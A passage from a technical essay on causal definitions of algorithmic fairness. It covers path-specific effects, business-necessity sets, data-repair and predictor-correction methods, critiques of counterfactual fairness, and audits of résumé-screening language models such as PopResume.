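The proof consists of two graphs, adapted from earlier work by Hardt, Price and Srebro, that produce identical data but receive opposite verdicts. The protected attribute A is −1 or 1 with equal probability. The outcome Y is 1 if, say, a borrower repays, and −1 otherwise. Both graphs have two features, X₁ and X₂, and X₁ is resolving. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability.

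In the first graph, A influences X₁, and X₁ influences Y:

Pr(Y = 1 | X₁) = σ(2X₁), and X₂ = X₁ − A

The best predictor uses X₁ alone. A's only route to the prediction runs through a resolving variable, so there is no unresolved discrimination.

In the second graph, A influences Y directly. The probability that Y = 1 is σ(2A), which is 88% in one group and 12% in the other. X₂ is Y plus random noise from a standard normal distribution, and X₁ = A + X₂. Someone who wants to predict Y starts from the odds e²ᴬ that A gives. Observing X₂ multiplies those odds by e raised to the power 2X₂, so that

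Pr(Y = 1 | A, X₂) = σ(2(A + X₂)) = σ(2X₁)

The formula is the same as before, but the predictor now uses A itself and X₂, which A reaches through Y. Neither route passes through X₁, so the predictor exhibits unresolved discrimination.

For the data to match in every other respect, X₁ must have the same distribution within each group in both graphs. In the second graph, X₁ equals A + Y plus noise, so Kilbertus and colleagues define X₁ in the first graph as a normal variable centred on A + 1 with probability σ(2A) and on A − 1 otherwise. No table, regression or error rate can then distinguish the two cases.

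The same pair of graphs shows the limits of *equalised odds*, a popular criterion that requires a predictor to be independent of the protected attribute A among people with the same true outcome. The score X₂ satisfies it in both graphs, even though A enters the score directly in the first (X₂ = X₁ − A) and affects it only through the true outcome in the second.

The proof is valid but relies on an unusual case. The two graphs imply different independences, so they can produce the same data only if the data are unfaithful to one of them. Here the unfaithfulness comes from the exact equation X₁ = A + X₂, which also makes the second verdict depend on how the predictor is written. A predictor that uses X₁ gives everyone the same score as one that uses A and X₂, but all of A's influence on the first predictor passes through the resolving variable. The Markov-boundary test fails for the same reason.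 It assumes that the boundary is unique, but X₁ alone and the pair A and X₂ each contain all the information about the score.

Influences among natural variables seldom cancel exactly, and Kilbertus and colleagues acknowledge that observed data can reveal unresolved discrimination under established conditions. But they argue that unfaithful data arise naturally when people design predictors. A score is an exact function of its inputs, and its designer may deliberately make influences cancel. The theorem is therefore more of a concern for automated scores than for a committee's decisions.

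### Differences that the protected attribute does not cause

The labels so far apply only to directed paths. Groups can also differ because of shared background causes. For example, migration history may leave two racial groups with different average ages, although race does not affect age. If age affects a decision, the groups will receive different decisions, but this difference does not arise through a directed path from race.

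Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, bring such differences in through the *standard fairness model*, a template that sorts the variables into four groups:

- the protected attribute A
- background variables Z, which A does not influence but which may share causes with it
- mediators W, which A may influence
- the outcome Y

The analyst does not have to decide which mediator influences which. The template still assumes no hidden common causes between the groups, apart from those that link A and Z.

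With this template, the analyst can split the observed gap into three parts by moving from one group's actual rate to the other's in three steps. As before, Y(1, W(0)) is the outcome if A were 1 but the mediators kept the values they would have if A were 0.

| Step | Average after the step |
|---|---|
| Start with group 0 as it is | E[Y(0, W(0)) given A = 0] |
| Change A for the direct arrow only | E[Y(1, W(0)) given A = 0] |
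| Let the mediators change too | E[Y(1, W(1)) given A = 0] |
| Switch to the people in group 1 | E[Y(1, W(1)) given A = 1] |

The differences between successive rows are the *direct*, *indirect* and *spurious* parts, and they add up exactly to the gap. The last step compares two sets of people under the same value of A, so any remaining difference comes from their backgrounds. The sizes of the direct and indirect parts can depend on which change comes first, so Plečko and Bareinboim recommend averaging the results from both orders.

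Suppose the credit score also rises by 0.2 for each unit of age, and the group with A = 1 is half a unit older on average. If age affects nothing else, the observed gap is 0.695, the sum of a direct part of 0.100, an indirect part of 0.495 and a spurious part of 0.100. Counterfactual fairness restricts only the direct and indirect parts.

A "spurious" difference here is one that the protected attribute does not cause, though it can still be harmful. In one example from Plečko and Bareinboim, a start-up hires accountants by their scores on a test. Older candidates do better, and women do better than men of the same age, but the female candidates are younger because women tend to leave the profession earlier. The company hires men and women at the same rate because an indirect part of 14 points in women's favour cancels a spurious part of 14 points against them.

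Plečko and Bareinboim suggest that this cancellation might be acceptable if women leave for other careers they prefer, but unfair if adverse conditions drive them out. Both cases fit the same graph with the same numbers, so the template cannot be used to distinguish them either. Anyone who labels age as acceptable is making a judgement about the history that produced the difference.

The variables an analyst accepts as legitimate form the *business-necessity set*, named after an employer's defence in US discrimination law. In the standard fairness model, this set can be empty, or it can contain all the background variables, all the mediators, or both. Real judgements may accept only some of the background variables or mediators. Plečko and Bareinboim imagine a lawsuit over COMPAS, a tool that courts in Broward County, Florida, used to predict whether people would reoffend within two years.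 The background variables are gender and age, and the mediators are juvenile offences, prior offences and the degree of the current charge. The imaginary judge permits the use of age, prior offences and charge degree but prohibits the use of gender and juvenile offences.

The analyst cannot apply this ruling with the three-part split, because the spurious part combines age with gender and the indirect part combines juvenile offences with prior offences. In a linear model, the analyst could multiply each background variable's coefficient by the difference in that variable's average between the groups, and count only gender's share. This works less well if the variables influence one another. For example, if a juvenile record affects the later count of offences, one path from race passes through a barred mediator and then an allowed one. The analyst again needs a rule for conflicting labels,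 which the ruling does not supply.

### How much influence an allowed path may carry

Marking a path as legitimate does not limit how strong its influence may be. A lender allowed to consider education could still give it ten times the weight that repayment records justify. Plečko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, propose a rule for predictions that sets this limit. The protected attribute must have no effect on the prediction along barred paths, and its effect along each allowed path must equal its effect on the true outcome along that path. If the credit example's coefficients described repayment itself, and the lender could use only the paths through education, the protected attribute's effect on the score would have to be 0.375 along those paths and zero along the others.

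They applied the rule to COMPAS, using the direct, indirect and spurious parts. The table gives the gap between non-White and White people in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. A positive figure means a higher rate for non-White people.

| Part of the gap | Actual reoffending | COMPAS predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | −0.1 ± 2.6 | 6.0 ± 3.0 |
| Indirect | 5.1 ± 1.2 | 7.7 ± 1.5 |
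| Spurious | 3.2 ± 1.5 | 3.8 ± 1.6 |

In this version of the imaginary case, the court allows only the spurious part. The predictions fail on the direct and indirect parts, which should be zero, but pass on the spurious part, because chance could explain the small difference between 3.8 and 3.2. A court that also accepted the mediators might still object to the indirect part, since it is about 1.5 times as large for the predictions as for reoffending.

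The rule connects two criteria that usually conflict. *Statistical parity* requires predictions to be independent of the protected attribute. *Predictive parity* requires people with the same prediction to have the same chance of the outcome across groups. If both hold, the groups have the same distribution of predictions and the same chance of the outcome at each prediction, so their overall outcome rates must be equal. When the rates differ, no predictor can satisfy both criteria.

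Plečko and Bareinboim place statistical parity and predictive parity at opposite ends of a range. If the business-necessity set is empty, every part of the disparity must be zero, which gives statistical parity. If the set contains every path, each part must match its real-world value, which leads towards predictive parity. They built a predictor from the COMPAS data for each of the four possible sets of variables. The predictor for the empty set came closest to statistical parity and was furthest from predictive parity. The opposite was true of the predictor that allowed both background variables and mediators.

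The ends of the range do not match the two criteria exactly. An empty set is stricter than statistical parity, since the accountancy company satisfied statistical parity even though two parts of its gap were not zero. Matching every path is a weaker requirement than predictive parity. If repayment depends on A and on diligence, a score that combines the correct effect of A with random noise meets this requirement, but people with the same score still have different chances of repaying, depending on their group. Plečko and Bareinboim show that predictive parity does hold for a predictor that learns the true probability of the outcome from all the recorded variables.

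The rule also takes the recorded outcome as its standard. If the police arrest members of one group more readily, and the records count arrests as reoffending, an allowed path may carry that bias into the predictions. A hiring tool trained on managers' past decisions may reproduce the managers' bias in the same way. Analysts who mark a path as legitimate in this sense also accept the process that produced the outcome data, at least along that path.

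An institution can also widen a disparity when it turns a score into a yes-or-no decision. Plecko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, imagine a company that had hired 49% of female and 51% of male applicants. A tool that predicts these probabilities correctly and selects everyone at or above 50% will hire all the men and none of the women, widening the gap from 2 percentage points to 100.

Gaps along allowed paths can widen in the same way. In a version of Plecko and Bareinboim's second example, applicants with a doctorate have a 60% chance of being hired and the rest have 10%, and 70% of men and 50% of women have doctorates. The gap in predicted chances is 10 points, all of it through the doctorate. The 50% cut-off selects all the applicants with doctorates and only them, so the gap in decisions is 20 points. A court that accepted the use of doctorates has not necessarily accepted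 the extra 10 points. Plecko and Bareinboim propose weak and strong forms of business necessity to deal with this widening, and say regulators need to give instructions on it.

### Age and other continuous attributes

These rules compare two groups, but age has no natural pair of values to compare. With 50 different ages, an analyst would have to check 1,225 pairs along every path. Edström, Barros and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning*, replace the comparisons with derivatives, which measure the effect of a very small change. The product of the derivatives on successive arrows along a barred path must be zero for everyone. Each derivative along an allowed path must be the same in the prediction model as in reality.

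The barred-path condition is stricter than an average effect of zero, because gains at one age cannot offset losses at another. The two conditions can also conflict. Edström and colleagues prove that if the direct arrow from X to the outcome is barred and the direct arrow from W is allowed, a predictor that meets both conditions exists if and only if

∂²E[Y | direct causes of Y] / ∂w ∂x = 0

The effect of the allowed variable must not depend on the barred one. Suppose each prior offence raises the risk of reoffending by four points at age 20 and by two points at age 50. A predictor that ignores age has to give a prior offence the same weight at both ages, so it cannot match the true effect at both. More data or computing power will not remove this conflict. The analyst has to decide how much accuracy on the allowed path to give up.

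Simulations by Edström and colleagues show why the allowed paths need their own condition. They trained a neural network on data in which the outcome was −X + Z + W plus noise, and X was correlated with both Z and W. When they barred only the direct influence of X, the network used Z and W as partial proxies for X, and their weights fell below the true value of 1.

Edström and colleagues also applied both conditions to COMPAS. They barred the direct influence of race, sex and age, and allowed any influence through prior offences and charge degree. Of the predictors with fairness constraints, the one they tuned most strongly for both conditions preserved the allowed influences best but left slightly more of the barred influence in place. Its predictive performance was similar to that of most of the others. They treated age as a protected attribute, whereas the imaginary judge had permitted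 its use, and the data cannot settle which choice is right.

### What counts as a proxy

Researchers also disagree about what "proxy" means. For Kilbertus and colleagues, a proxy is a variable that is downstream of the protected attribute and that the analyst objects to using. Other researchers often mean any variable from which someone could guess the protected attribute. In their paper on *CausalPre*, another method for cleaning training data, Zheng, Jiang and Tan (2025) say that attributes may act as proxies "particularly when strong correlations exist". Salimi and colleagues likewise note that a department is not a proxy for gender if the two are independent.

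Correlation alone is too broad a test for deciding which variables to bar. At Berkeley, department was quite a good clue to an applicant's sex, because so few women applied to departments A and B. A correlational test would therefore count department as a proxy, even if the analyst considered it a resolving variable. Zheng and colleagues avoid this problem by separately labelling attributes as admissible or inadmissible. They also have a category for attributes irrelevant to the sensitive ones, which the two-way division in *Capuchin* lacks.

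Salimi and colleagues also object to the interventional definition of proxy discrimination. Suppose one department admits only qualified men and another only qualified women, and half the applicants of each sex apply to each. If half of each sex is qualified, the college admits a quarter of the men and a quarter of the women. Each department rejects every applicant of one gender. Yet when gender is treated as its own proxy, the definition does not count this as discrimination, because changing everyone's gender would leave the college's overall admission rate unchanged.

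The example shows that an average can hide discrimination, but it is less damaging to the idea of a proxy. Kilbertus and colleagues introduced proxies so that analysts could study something other than gender itself, such as a name. They also define an individual version of the test, which compares people with the same features and detects the discrimination if department is one of those features.

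The causal definition of a proxy can be too narrow. In the redlining example from Zhang and colleagues, race influences where an applicant lives, so an analyst can label the zip code a proxy. Plečko and Bareinboim instead give zip code as an example of a background variable, which race does not influence but which may share causes with race. If past segregation explains both an applicant's race and the family's address, no directed path runs from race through the zip code to the loan. The zip code is then not a proxy as Kilbertus and colleagues define it, and a lender's heavy reliance on it would not count as unresolved discrimination. An analyst who wants to bar its use in that graph has to object to the spurious part of the gap, which comes from the shared causes.

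## Removing the impermissible influence from data and models

After an institution decides which paths to bar, its records, and perhaps its scoring model, usually still carry the barred influence. An analyst can correct the records before anyone trains a model on them, change how the model makes predictions, or control its output. All of these methods depend on an assumed graph or on labels that stand in for one.

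### Repairing past records

In 2016 Zhang and colleagues proposed two repairs for records that fail their block-set test. Both use the subgroups q defined by the decision's direct causes and shrink the gap between men and women in each subgroup where it reaches the threshold τ.

One repair replaces the decision's probability table, which gives the chance Pr(e | c, q) of each decision e for each sex c in each subgroup. The analyst looks for the new table Pr′ that differs least from the old one, by minimising

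Σ β × [Pr′(e | c, q) − Pr(e | c, q)]², summed over all e, c and q

while keeping every subgroup's gap below τ. The weight β is larger for combinations that are more common in the data. Standard software can solve this kind of problem, known as quadratic programming. The analyst then generates a new set of records from the graph, using the new table for the decision and the old tables for everything else.

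The other repair flips decisions in the existing records. Where men's admission rate is too far above women's, the analyst picks rejected women at random and marks them as admitted until the gap falls to τ. Where women's rate is too far above men's, the analyst marks some admitted women as rejected.

Repairing each gap separately can create an overall gap where there was almost none. In the invented university whose gaps cancel out, men lead by five or six points among low scorers and women lead by ten among high scorers. With a five-point threshold, flipping admits five more low-scoring women to computer science and turns away 15 high-scoring women in each major. Women's overall admission rate falls from 42.7% to 41.2%, while men's stays at 42.5%. The probability-table repair would mostly raise the rate of high-scoring men instead. There are fewer of them, so changing their rate counts as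 a smaller change. Either way, men end up more than a point ahead overall, because both repairs stop once each gap is down to five points and the university has more low scorers than high scorers.

Zhang and colleagues compared their repairs on the two census datasets with a naive method, which shuffles people's recorded sex at random, and with two older methods from Žliobaitė and colleagues, massaging and preferential sampling. Massaging changes the decisions in borderline cases, and preferential sampling duplicates some cases and drops others.

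| Repair | Adult records changed | Dutch records changed |
|---|---|---|
| New probability table | 676 | 8,776 |
| Flipped decisions | 790 | 8,838 |
| Shuffling sex at random | 29,836 | 31,908 |
| Massaging | 31,506 | 30,032 |
| Preferential sampling | 14,962 | 19,998 |

The older methods, massaging and preferential sampling, handle one explanatory attribute at a time, so Zhang and colleagues applied them to each attribute in turn. Of the 376 Adult subgroups, 139 started with gaps above five points. Massaging left 97 subgroups above that threshold, and preferential sampling left 108. In the Dutch data, massaging left four of the 12 subgroups above it, and preferential sampling left eight.

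The comparison favours the newer repairs because the older methods were not designed to meet this standard. The Adult figures are also less impressive than they look, since many of the gaps that the repairs removed were probably due to chance. In the Dutch data, where the gaps were too large to be due to chance, the repairs had to change about 15% of the records. Neither repair addresses indirect discrimination.

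### Repairing data without a graph

*CausalPre*, the 2025 method from Zheng and colleagues, also covers indirect influence and does not ask the user for a graph. The user labels attributes as sensitive, inadmissible, admissible or unrelated to the sensitive ones. The method then generates new records from the distribution

Pr(all attributes except the decision) × Pr(decision | admissible and unrelated attributes)

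The left-hand factor stays as it is in the original data. In an example about hiring for manual labour, women and men therefore keep their actual range of physical strength, and only the hiring decisions change. Some earlier methods only require the decision to be independent of sex among people of equal strength. They can meet this requirement with records in which every woman is weak and every man is strong, and a model trained on those records would learn a false relationship between sex and strength.

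The practical difficulty is the number of attribute combinations. Twenty attributes with ten values each have 10²⁰ combinations, far too many to count. CausalPre puts strongly related attributes into small, overlapping groups, estimates each group's distribution, and combines the results. On a census dataset with 196,130 records and 28 attributes, it finished within two minutes. Zheng and colleagues trained three types of model on the repaired data and compared the odds of a favourable prediction for people with the same admissible attributes. The disparity fell by 59% to 77%, while predictive performance fell by less than 0.7%.

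CausalPre doesn't need a causal graph, but it still relies on causal knowledge, which the user supplies through the labels. If a user wrongly labels postcode as unrelated to race, CausalPre will keep it as a legitimate cause of the decision, along with any influence of race it carries. A variant allows partial repair by mixing the fair distribution with the original one, but on two of the three datasets, some discrimination could remain even when the fair distribution made up 99% of the mixture.

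### Correcting the predictor

An analyst who cannot or does not want to alter the data can adjust the predictor instead. Kilbertus and colleagues show how to do this for a proxy that also influences another input. Let P be a postcode rating, X a savings rating and A the protected attribute, and suppose that

P = αA + N₁

X = γA + βP + N₂

score = aP + bX

where N₁ and N₂ stand for all other causes. If someone set the postcode to p for everybody, the score would be

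(a + bβ)p + b(γA + N₂)

The postcode has no overall effect if a = −bβ, which makes the score b(X − βP). If each postcode point adds half a point to the savings rating, the lender subtracts half a point from the rating for each postcode point. Leaving the postcode out would not be enough, because it would still affect the score through the savings rating. The term γA remains in the score, since this procedure removes the influence of the proxy, not that of the protected attribute.

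The lender has to know β, which it can estimate by regressing savings on both postcode and A, provided that postcode and savings have no hidden common cause. Leaving A out biases the estimate because A influences both postcode and savings. Suppose α = γ = 1, β = 0.5, and N₁ has the same variance as A. Regressing savings on postcode alone then gives a coefficient of 1 instead of 0.5. A lender using that coefficient would subtract twice as much as it should, and applicants would lower their scores by moving to a better area.

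Removing everything except the influence that passes through a resolving variable is harder. In the four-path credit example, suppose that the lender accepts education M and bars all other influence of A, including the path through the postcode rating R alone. Kilbertus and colleagues find that a predictor without access to A has no general way to do this short of dropping the postcode, which also closes the accepted path through education and then postcode. A predictor with access to A can use

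score = 0.6M + 0.3R − 0.12A

where the last term offsets the 0.4 × 0.3 that reaches the score through the postcode alone. To remove the influence of group membership, the lender therefore has to record it and use it. Two applicants with the same education and postcode will get different scores if they belong to different groups. This is also the score that failed the justifiable-fairness test in *Capuchin*.

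Silvia Chiappa's *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2019) corrects the applicant's attributes instead of the formula. Suppose an applicant has A = 1, an education of 1.2 and a postcode rating of 1.5. Without the direct influence of A on where people live, the postcode rating would have been 1.1, so the corrected score is 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.3 × 1.1 = 1.05. The original formula gives 1.27, and the difference of 0.22 is the barred influence. In a linear model, correcting the attributes gives the same score as correcting the formula. In other models, the analyst has to infer everything else that determined this applicant's postcode, and two models that fit the data equally well can give different answers for the same person.

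Razieh Nabi and Ilya Shpitser's *Fair Inference on Outcomes* (2018) builds the restriction into the fitting of the model. The analyst chooses the parameters that make the data most likely, subject to

ε₁ ≤ estimated effect along the barred paths ≤ ε₂

The limits allow a small tolerance around zero. The method works only if the data determine the effect, so it fails when there is a recanting witness. It also restricts only an average, so gaps in opposite directions can cancel. The derivative method of Edström and colleagues prevents this. New applicants are another problem, because they come from the actual world and the fitted model describes a fairer one. Nabi and Shpitser therefore predict only from attributes whose distribution the restriction did not change and average over the rest, which discards information about the applicant.

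Several recent methods try to avoid specifying a causal model. In *FairPFN*, Robertson, Hollmann and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on data from about 1.5 million randomly generated causal models. From each model, they generated biased data and a second set of outcomes with all the arrows leaving the protected attribute cut, and the network learned to predict these outcomes from the biased data. It can then make predictions on a new dataset without further training. On law-school and census data, changing the protected attribute altered the network's predictions by less than one percentage point on average, and its accuracy was close to that of an unrestricted model.

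The network does not need a graph, partly because its task is easier. Robertson and colleagues assume that nothing else causes the protected attribute, so any variable associated with it must be one of its effects. When this assumption fails, the network behaves like an ordinary predictor and removes none of the attribute's influence. The network handles only one protected attribute with two values, and in the law-school data, removing the influence of race made its predictions more closely associated with sex. It also removes influence along every path, so a lender who considers the path through education permissible cannot use the network.

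### Stories written by language models

The methods so far produce one prediction per person. A language model that invents a person's profile produces several attributes, and each can influence the next. Okanović and colleagues developed Causally Fair Generation, published in October 2026, for this case. Their example is an analyst who tests an employment service with invented applicants and asks for a story about a 40-year-old woman that includes her education, job and salary. The analyst accepts the influence of sex through education but not its direct influence on employment or salary. The method has five steps:

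1. A language model lists the attributes that the request supplies and those it asks for.
2. The system estimates from survey data how the requested attributes are distributed among similar people.
3. It takes a causal graph from a library or asks a language model to propose one.
4. The user chooses which effects to remove and which variables to accept, and the system adapts the survey data. It preserves people's ranks, so a woman whose salary is at the 70th percentile among comparable women receives the salary at the 70th percentile among comparable men.
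5. The system draws a record from the adapted data and tells the language model to write a story containing exactly those values. It checks the story and asks again if a value is wrong.

Because the system adapts the data before it looks up the answer, an analyst can also work backwards, supplying age, education, job and salary and asking for the person's sex. With all effects removed, the sex the system picks depends only on age.

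Okanović and colleagues tested the method with four openly available Qwen, Llama and Gemma models of different sizes. They used three US surveys, covering substance use, health and employment, and one synthetic population. Another language model extracted the attributes from the stories. The table gives the average size of each effect in percentage points, before and after removal. An intermediate attribute, such as income in the substance-use data, can influence the final attribute.

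| Effect removed | Intermediate: before | Intermediate: after | Final: before | Final: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 5.6 | 0.8 | 6.8 | 1.3 |
| Indirect | 3.3 | 1.0 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| Spurious | 0.8 | 0.1 | 3.0 | 0.1 |
| All three (total gap) | 8.7 | 0.6 | 6.6 | 0.5 |

The results hardly differ between the four models because the language model does not choose anyone's salary or education (step 5), so its own biases about these attributes cannot appear. Giving a model the correct probabilities is not enough to achieve this. When Okanović and colleagues put them in the prompt and let the Llama model choose, its error in reproducing the total gap in final outcomes was 12.4 points, compared with 4.1 points with no data at all and 0.6 with Causally Fair Generation. But the method controls only the listed attributes, so a story can give a woman the right salary and still describe her in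 stereotyped terms.

The evidence that the method retains accepted paths is weaker. In the synthetic population, the indirect effect of sex on the chance of a low salary was 7.0 points. Okanović and colleagues accepted the paths through education and removed the rest of the indirect effect, yet the effect in the stories was still 7.3 points. It should have shrunk, because sex also affects salary through employment without passing through education. By a rough calculation from the equations behind the data, this path carries about a third of the indirect effect. The result was more convincing when they removed every effect outside the accepted paths, which reduced the total gap from 9.3 to 4.2 points, close to what the accepted paths should produce.

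### Policies that serve every goal worse

Nilforoshan and colleagues object to the aim of designing decisions this way. They prove that when a policy is built to satisfy causal definitions of fairness, there is almost always an alternative that everyone whose goals fall within a certain range would prefer.

Their college has a limited number of places. The value of admitting an applicant with observed attributes x is

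u(x) = Pr(graduates if admitted | x) + λ × [1 if the applicant belongs to the target group, otherwise 0]

Stakeholders differ only in how much they value diversity compared with graduation, expressed as λ ≥ 0. One policy *strongly Pareto-dominates* another if it stays within the college's capacity and every stakeholder prefers it. The theorem is that, for almost every distribution of applicants, every policy that satisfies path-specific fairness, including counterfactual fairness, has an alternative that strongly Pareto-dominates it.

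A policy that no other policy dominates must admit the applicants in each group who are most likely to graduate. Otherwise the college could swap a weaker admitted applicant for a stronger rejected one from the same group, gaining graduates without losing diversity. The policy therefore needs one cut-off per group. With two groups and a fixed number of places, choosing one cut-off determines the other, so the college can adjust only one number. The fairness condition has to hold in several subgroups at once, and one number can satisfy all of these requirements only by coincidence. "Almost every" means that such coincidences have probability zero if one draws the distribution at random from a smooth range of possibilities.

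A second theorem shows that if the college sees only race and test score, and fairness must hold for every combination of the two, the college has to admit everyone with equal probability, whatever their score. Suppose the applicants with the highest chance of admission have an 80% chance. Fairness requires that their average chance would also be 80% if race had influenced their scores as it does in the other group. Their scores would then have ranged from low to high, but nobody's chance exceeds 80%, so the average can be 80% only if every applicant in the other group has a chance of exactly 80%. The same reasoning applies in the opposite direction, so everyone in the first group must have that chance too. In a simulation with 100,000 applicants, this lottery produced fewer graduates and a less diverse class than an available alternative.

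The lottery result assumes that race affects test scores unpredictably and that it affects everything the college sees along the barred paths. If race shifted everyone's score by the same amount, cut-offs that differed by that amount would be fair. If the college also recorded age, and race did not affect it, selecting by age alone would be fair, though hardly better than a lottery.

Choosing different attributes can also avoid the damage altogether. In the graph that Nilforoshan and colleagues use, the barred path runs from race through opportunity to the test score, and graduation depends only on preparation and admission. If a college could measure preparation directly, it could admit the best-prepared applicants. This policy would satisfy the path constraint, because preparation does not lie on the barred path, and it would produce as many graduates as any other policy could. The theorem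 does not cover this case, because it assumes that changing race along the barred path also changes an applicant's expected value to the college, and that this change varies. Much of the damage in the admissions example therefore comes from using a test score that mixes accepted and barred influences.

A defender of causal fairness can also reply that these utilities do not measure fairness. They count graduates and members of the target group, but give no weight to whether the college treated an applicant differently because of race. Any rule that restricts the pursuit of a goal is likely to reduce how fully the goal is met, and this alone does not make the rule wrong. The dominating policies also generally use race, either through separate cut-offs or in estimating who will graduate, so someone who objects to the direct use of race would reject many of them.

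The reply works well for a ban on direct discrimination, but much less well for the lottery. Few people who want to protect disadvantaged applicants would choose a rule that admits fewer of them and ignores their preparation. The theorems are therefore a serious warning against using counterfactual fairness as a design rule when the available measures are poor, but not against using path-specific effects to find out what happened in past decisions. Nilforoshan and colleagues would rather state the desired outcomes openly, including diversity, and choose the policy that best achieves them. They acknowledge that this requires estimating the consequences of each decision and agreeing on how much each outcome matters.

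### The accuracy cost of closing each path

Closing a path can also make predictions less accurate, by an amount that may differ from path to path. In *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (2025), Plečko and Bareinboim define the *path-specific excess loss* as the increase in a predictor's error when the analyst closes one more path. These increases add up to the total increase in error from closing all the paths. Dividing the reduction in the group gap by the excess loss gives the fairness gained per unit of accuracy lost.

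In the credit example, suppose that the coefficients describe actual repayment, half the applicants have A = 1, and the lender closes paths by subtracting their influence from the predictions. Subtracting a total influence of k, while keeping the average prediction correct, then raises the mean squared error by k²/4.

| Order of closing | Cost of the direct path | Cost of the indirect paths | Total |
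|---|---|---|---|
| Direct path first | 0.0025 | 0.0860 | 0.0885 |
| Indirect paths first | 0.0272 | 0.0613 | 0.0885 |

Closing the direct path adds about eleven times as much squared error if the lender closes it last, because squared error grows faster as the changes accumulate. Averaged over the two orders, the increase is 0.015 for the direct path and 0.074 for the indirect ones. The gaps removed are 0.100 and 0.495, so the increase per unit of gap removed is about the same for both.

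The losses in accuracy differ when closing a path also discards information about individuals. A lender that may not use A, and so drops the postcode, also loses everything else the postcode reveals about repayment. If those other influences on the postcode have a variance of 1, losing them adds 0.09 to the error, slightly more than closing all four paths by subtraction does. Both figures measure error in predicting recorded repayment. If past discrimination made repayment harder for one group, for example through higher interest rates, part of the apparent loss in accuracy comes from no longer predicting the effects of that discrimination.

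## What path-by-path audits find and how much depends on the graph

Someone has to establish that a path carries an influence before an institution closes it. Yu, Park and Moon (2026) tried to do this in *PopResume* for language models that screen job applications. They measured how sex and race affect the models' scores and split each effect by path.

Yu and colleagues generated 60,884 résumés for registered nurses, schoolteachers, software developers, accountants and construction labourers. They did this because real résumés seldom state an applicant's race, and inserting names into existing résumés, as earlier audits usually did, breaks the natural links between sex, race and qualifications. They took each applicant's sex, race, age, state and education from a US census survey of people working in that occupation. They estimated years of experience from a household survey, then drew a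 first name to match the applicant's sex and age and a surname to match their race. They used fixed rules to turn each profile into a résumé.

Education and experience count as qualifications, which Yu and colleagues treat as the business-necessity path, while name and address count as proxies. The natural direct effect is the influence that passes through neither qualifications nor proxies. Because qualifications and proxies may affect each other, Yu and colleagues average over the two orders in which an analyst could switch them.

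Each model read a job description and a résumé and gave a suitability score from 0 to 100. Four models read the résumés as text, and four read them as images, with and without a photo of the applicant. Five occupations, three formats, two protected attributes and four models per format make 120 cases. The table shows how many cases fit each of five patterns and gives one example of each from the comparison of men and women. Positive figures favour men, and an asterisk marks an effect whose 95% interval includes zero.

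| Pattern | Cases | Example | Total | Direct | Proxies | Qualifications |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effect, though the résumé does not state sex or race | 49 of 80 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, accountants | 1.1 | 5.3 | −6.2 | 2.0 |
| Direct and indirect effects cancel | 6 of 120 | Mistral 7B, construction labourers | 0.2* | −2.4 | 2.4 | 0.2* |
| Qualifications alone | 6 of 120 | Llama 3.1 8B, teachers | 1.0 | 0.1* | 0.1* | 0.8 |
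| Proxies alone | 6 of 120 | Qwen2.5-VL 7B with photos, nurses | 0.3 | −0.1* | 0.6 | −0.2* |
| Both proxies and qualifications | 53 of 120 | Llama 3.1 8B, software developers | 1.2 | −0.1* | −1.5 | 2.8 |

A case can fit more than one pattern. The total effects are small, exceeding three points in only three of the 120 cases, but some combine opposing effects that an auditor would miss by looking only at totals. Yu and colleagues conclude that removing sex and race from a résumé does not prevent discrimination, because models can infer both from what remains and use them directly.

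### What a direct effect can be when the model sees only a résumé

The 49 cases are weak evidence for that conclusion. The model receives only what is on the page, so sex can affect the score only through something there. Yu and colleagues report that the text depends only on the applicant's name, state, education, experience and age, plus schools, employers and job descriptions drawn from the same pools for both sexes. If an analyst holds the listed attributes exactly fixed, men's and women's résumés differ only by chance. The true direct effect in the cases without photos should therefore be zero.

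A model may well guess an applicant's sex from the name and raise or lower the applicant's score, but that influence belongs to the proxy path because it passes through the name. Unlisted features of the résumé are also an unlikely explanation, since the rules that produce them do not use sex or race.

The coarse categories in the analysis are a better candidate. To keep the estimates stable, Yu and colleagues reduced first names to male-typical, female-typical or neutral, with a separate label for the age group each name suggests. They also reduced surnames to four groups, states to four regions and seven levels of education to three. The model, however, received the actual name and degree. Suppose a model gives 80 points to anyone with a bachelor's degree and 70 to anyone with an associate's degree, and uses no other information. Both degrees fall into the middle category. If 70% of the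 women in that category and 60% of the men have a bachelor's degree, the women average 77 points and the men 76. The analysis would report a one-point direct effect in favour of women, although the model did not use sex.

The direct effect is also hard to estimate because it depends on how the model scores men with women's names, and the data contain very few of them. Errors in that estimate shift points between the direct effect and the proxy effect without changing the total. The results look much as one would expect from such errors. In the comparisons of men and women without photos, eight direct effects exceed two points in size, and each is paired with a proxy effect of more than two points in the opposite direction.

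An auditor of a language model can avoid this difficulty because the model will score any résumé it receives. The auditor can write a résumé for a man with a woman's name and submit it, instead of estimating how he would fare. Testing the method on a made-up scorer that uses only the degree would also show how large a false direct effect the method produces. Yu and colleagues suggest tests with deliberately biased models but leave them to future work.

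A photo's influence does count as direct in this graph, because a photo shows sex and race and is not among the listed mediators. Yu and colleagues report that the direct effect grew noticeably in 8 of 20 pairs of cases when they added photos. Their tables contain 40 such pairs, and the estimated direct effect is larger with the photo in 26 and smaller in 14. The total effects give a clearer comparison, since they do not depend on the name and education categories and only the photo changed. With photos added, GPT-4o's scores shifted towards non-White applicants by 0.4 to 0.6 points in all five occupations. When InternVL2 scored construction labourers, men's advantage grew from 0.1 to 7.2 points.

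Among software developers, the qualification effects favoured men by 1.4 to 2.8 points in all four text models. But the dataset contains only people who already work in the occupation, and both sex and education affect who does. Occupation is therefore a collider held fixed in the data, like the stop in police records. The figures describe how qualifications differ between men and women who work as developers, which need not match the effect of sex on qualifications.

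### Newer models and simpler tests

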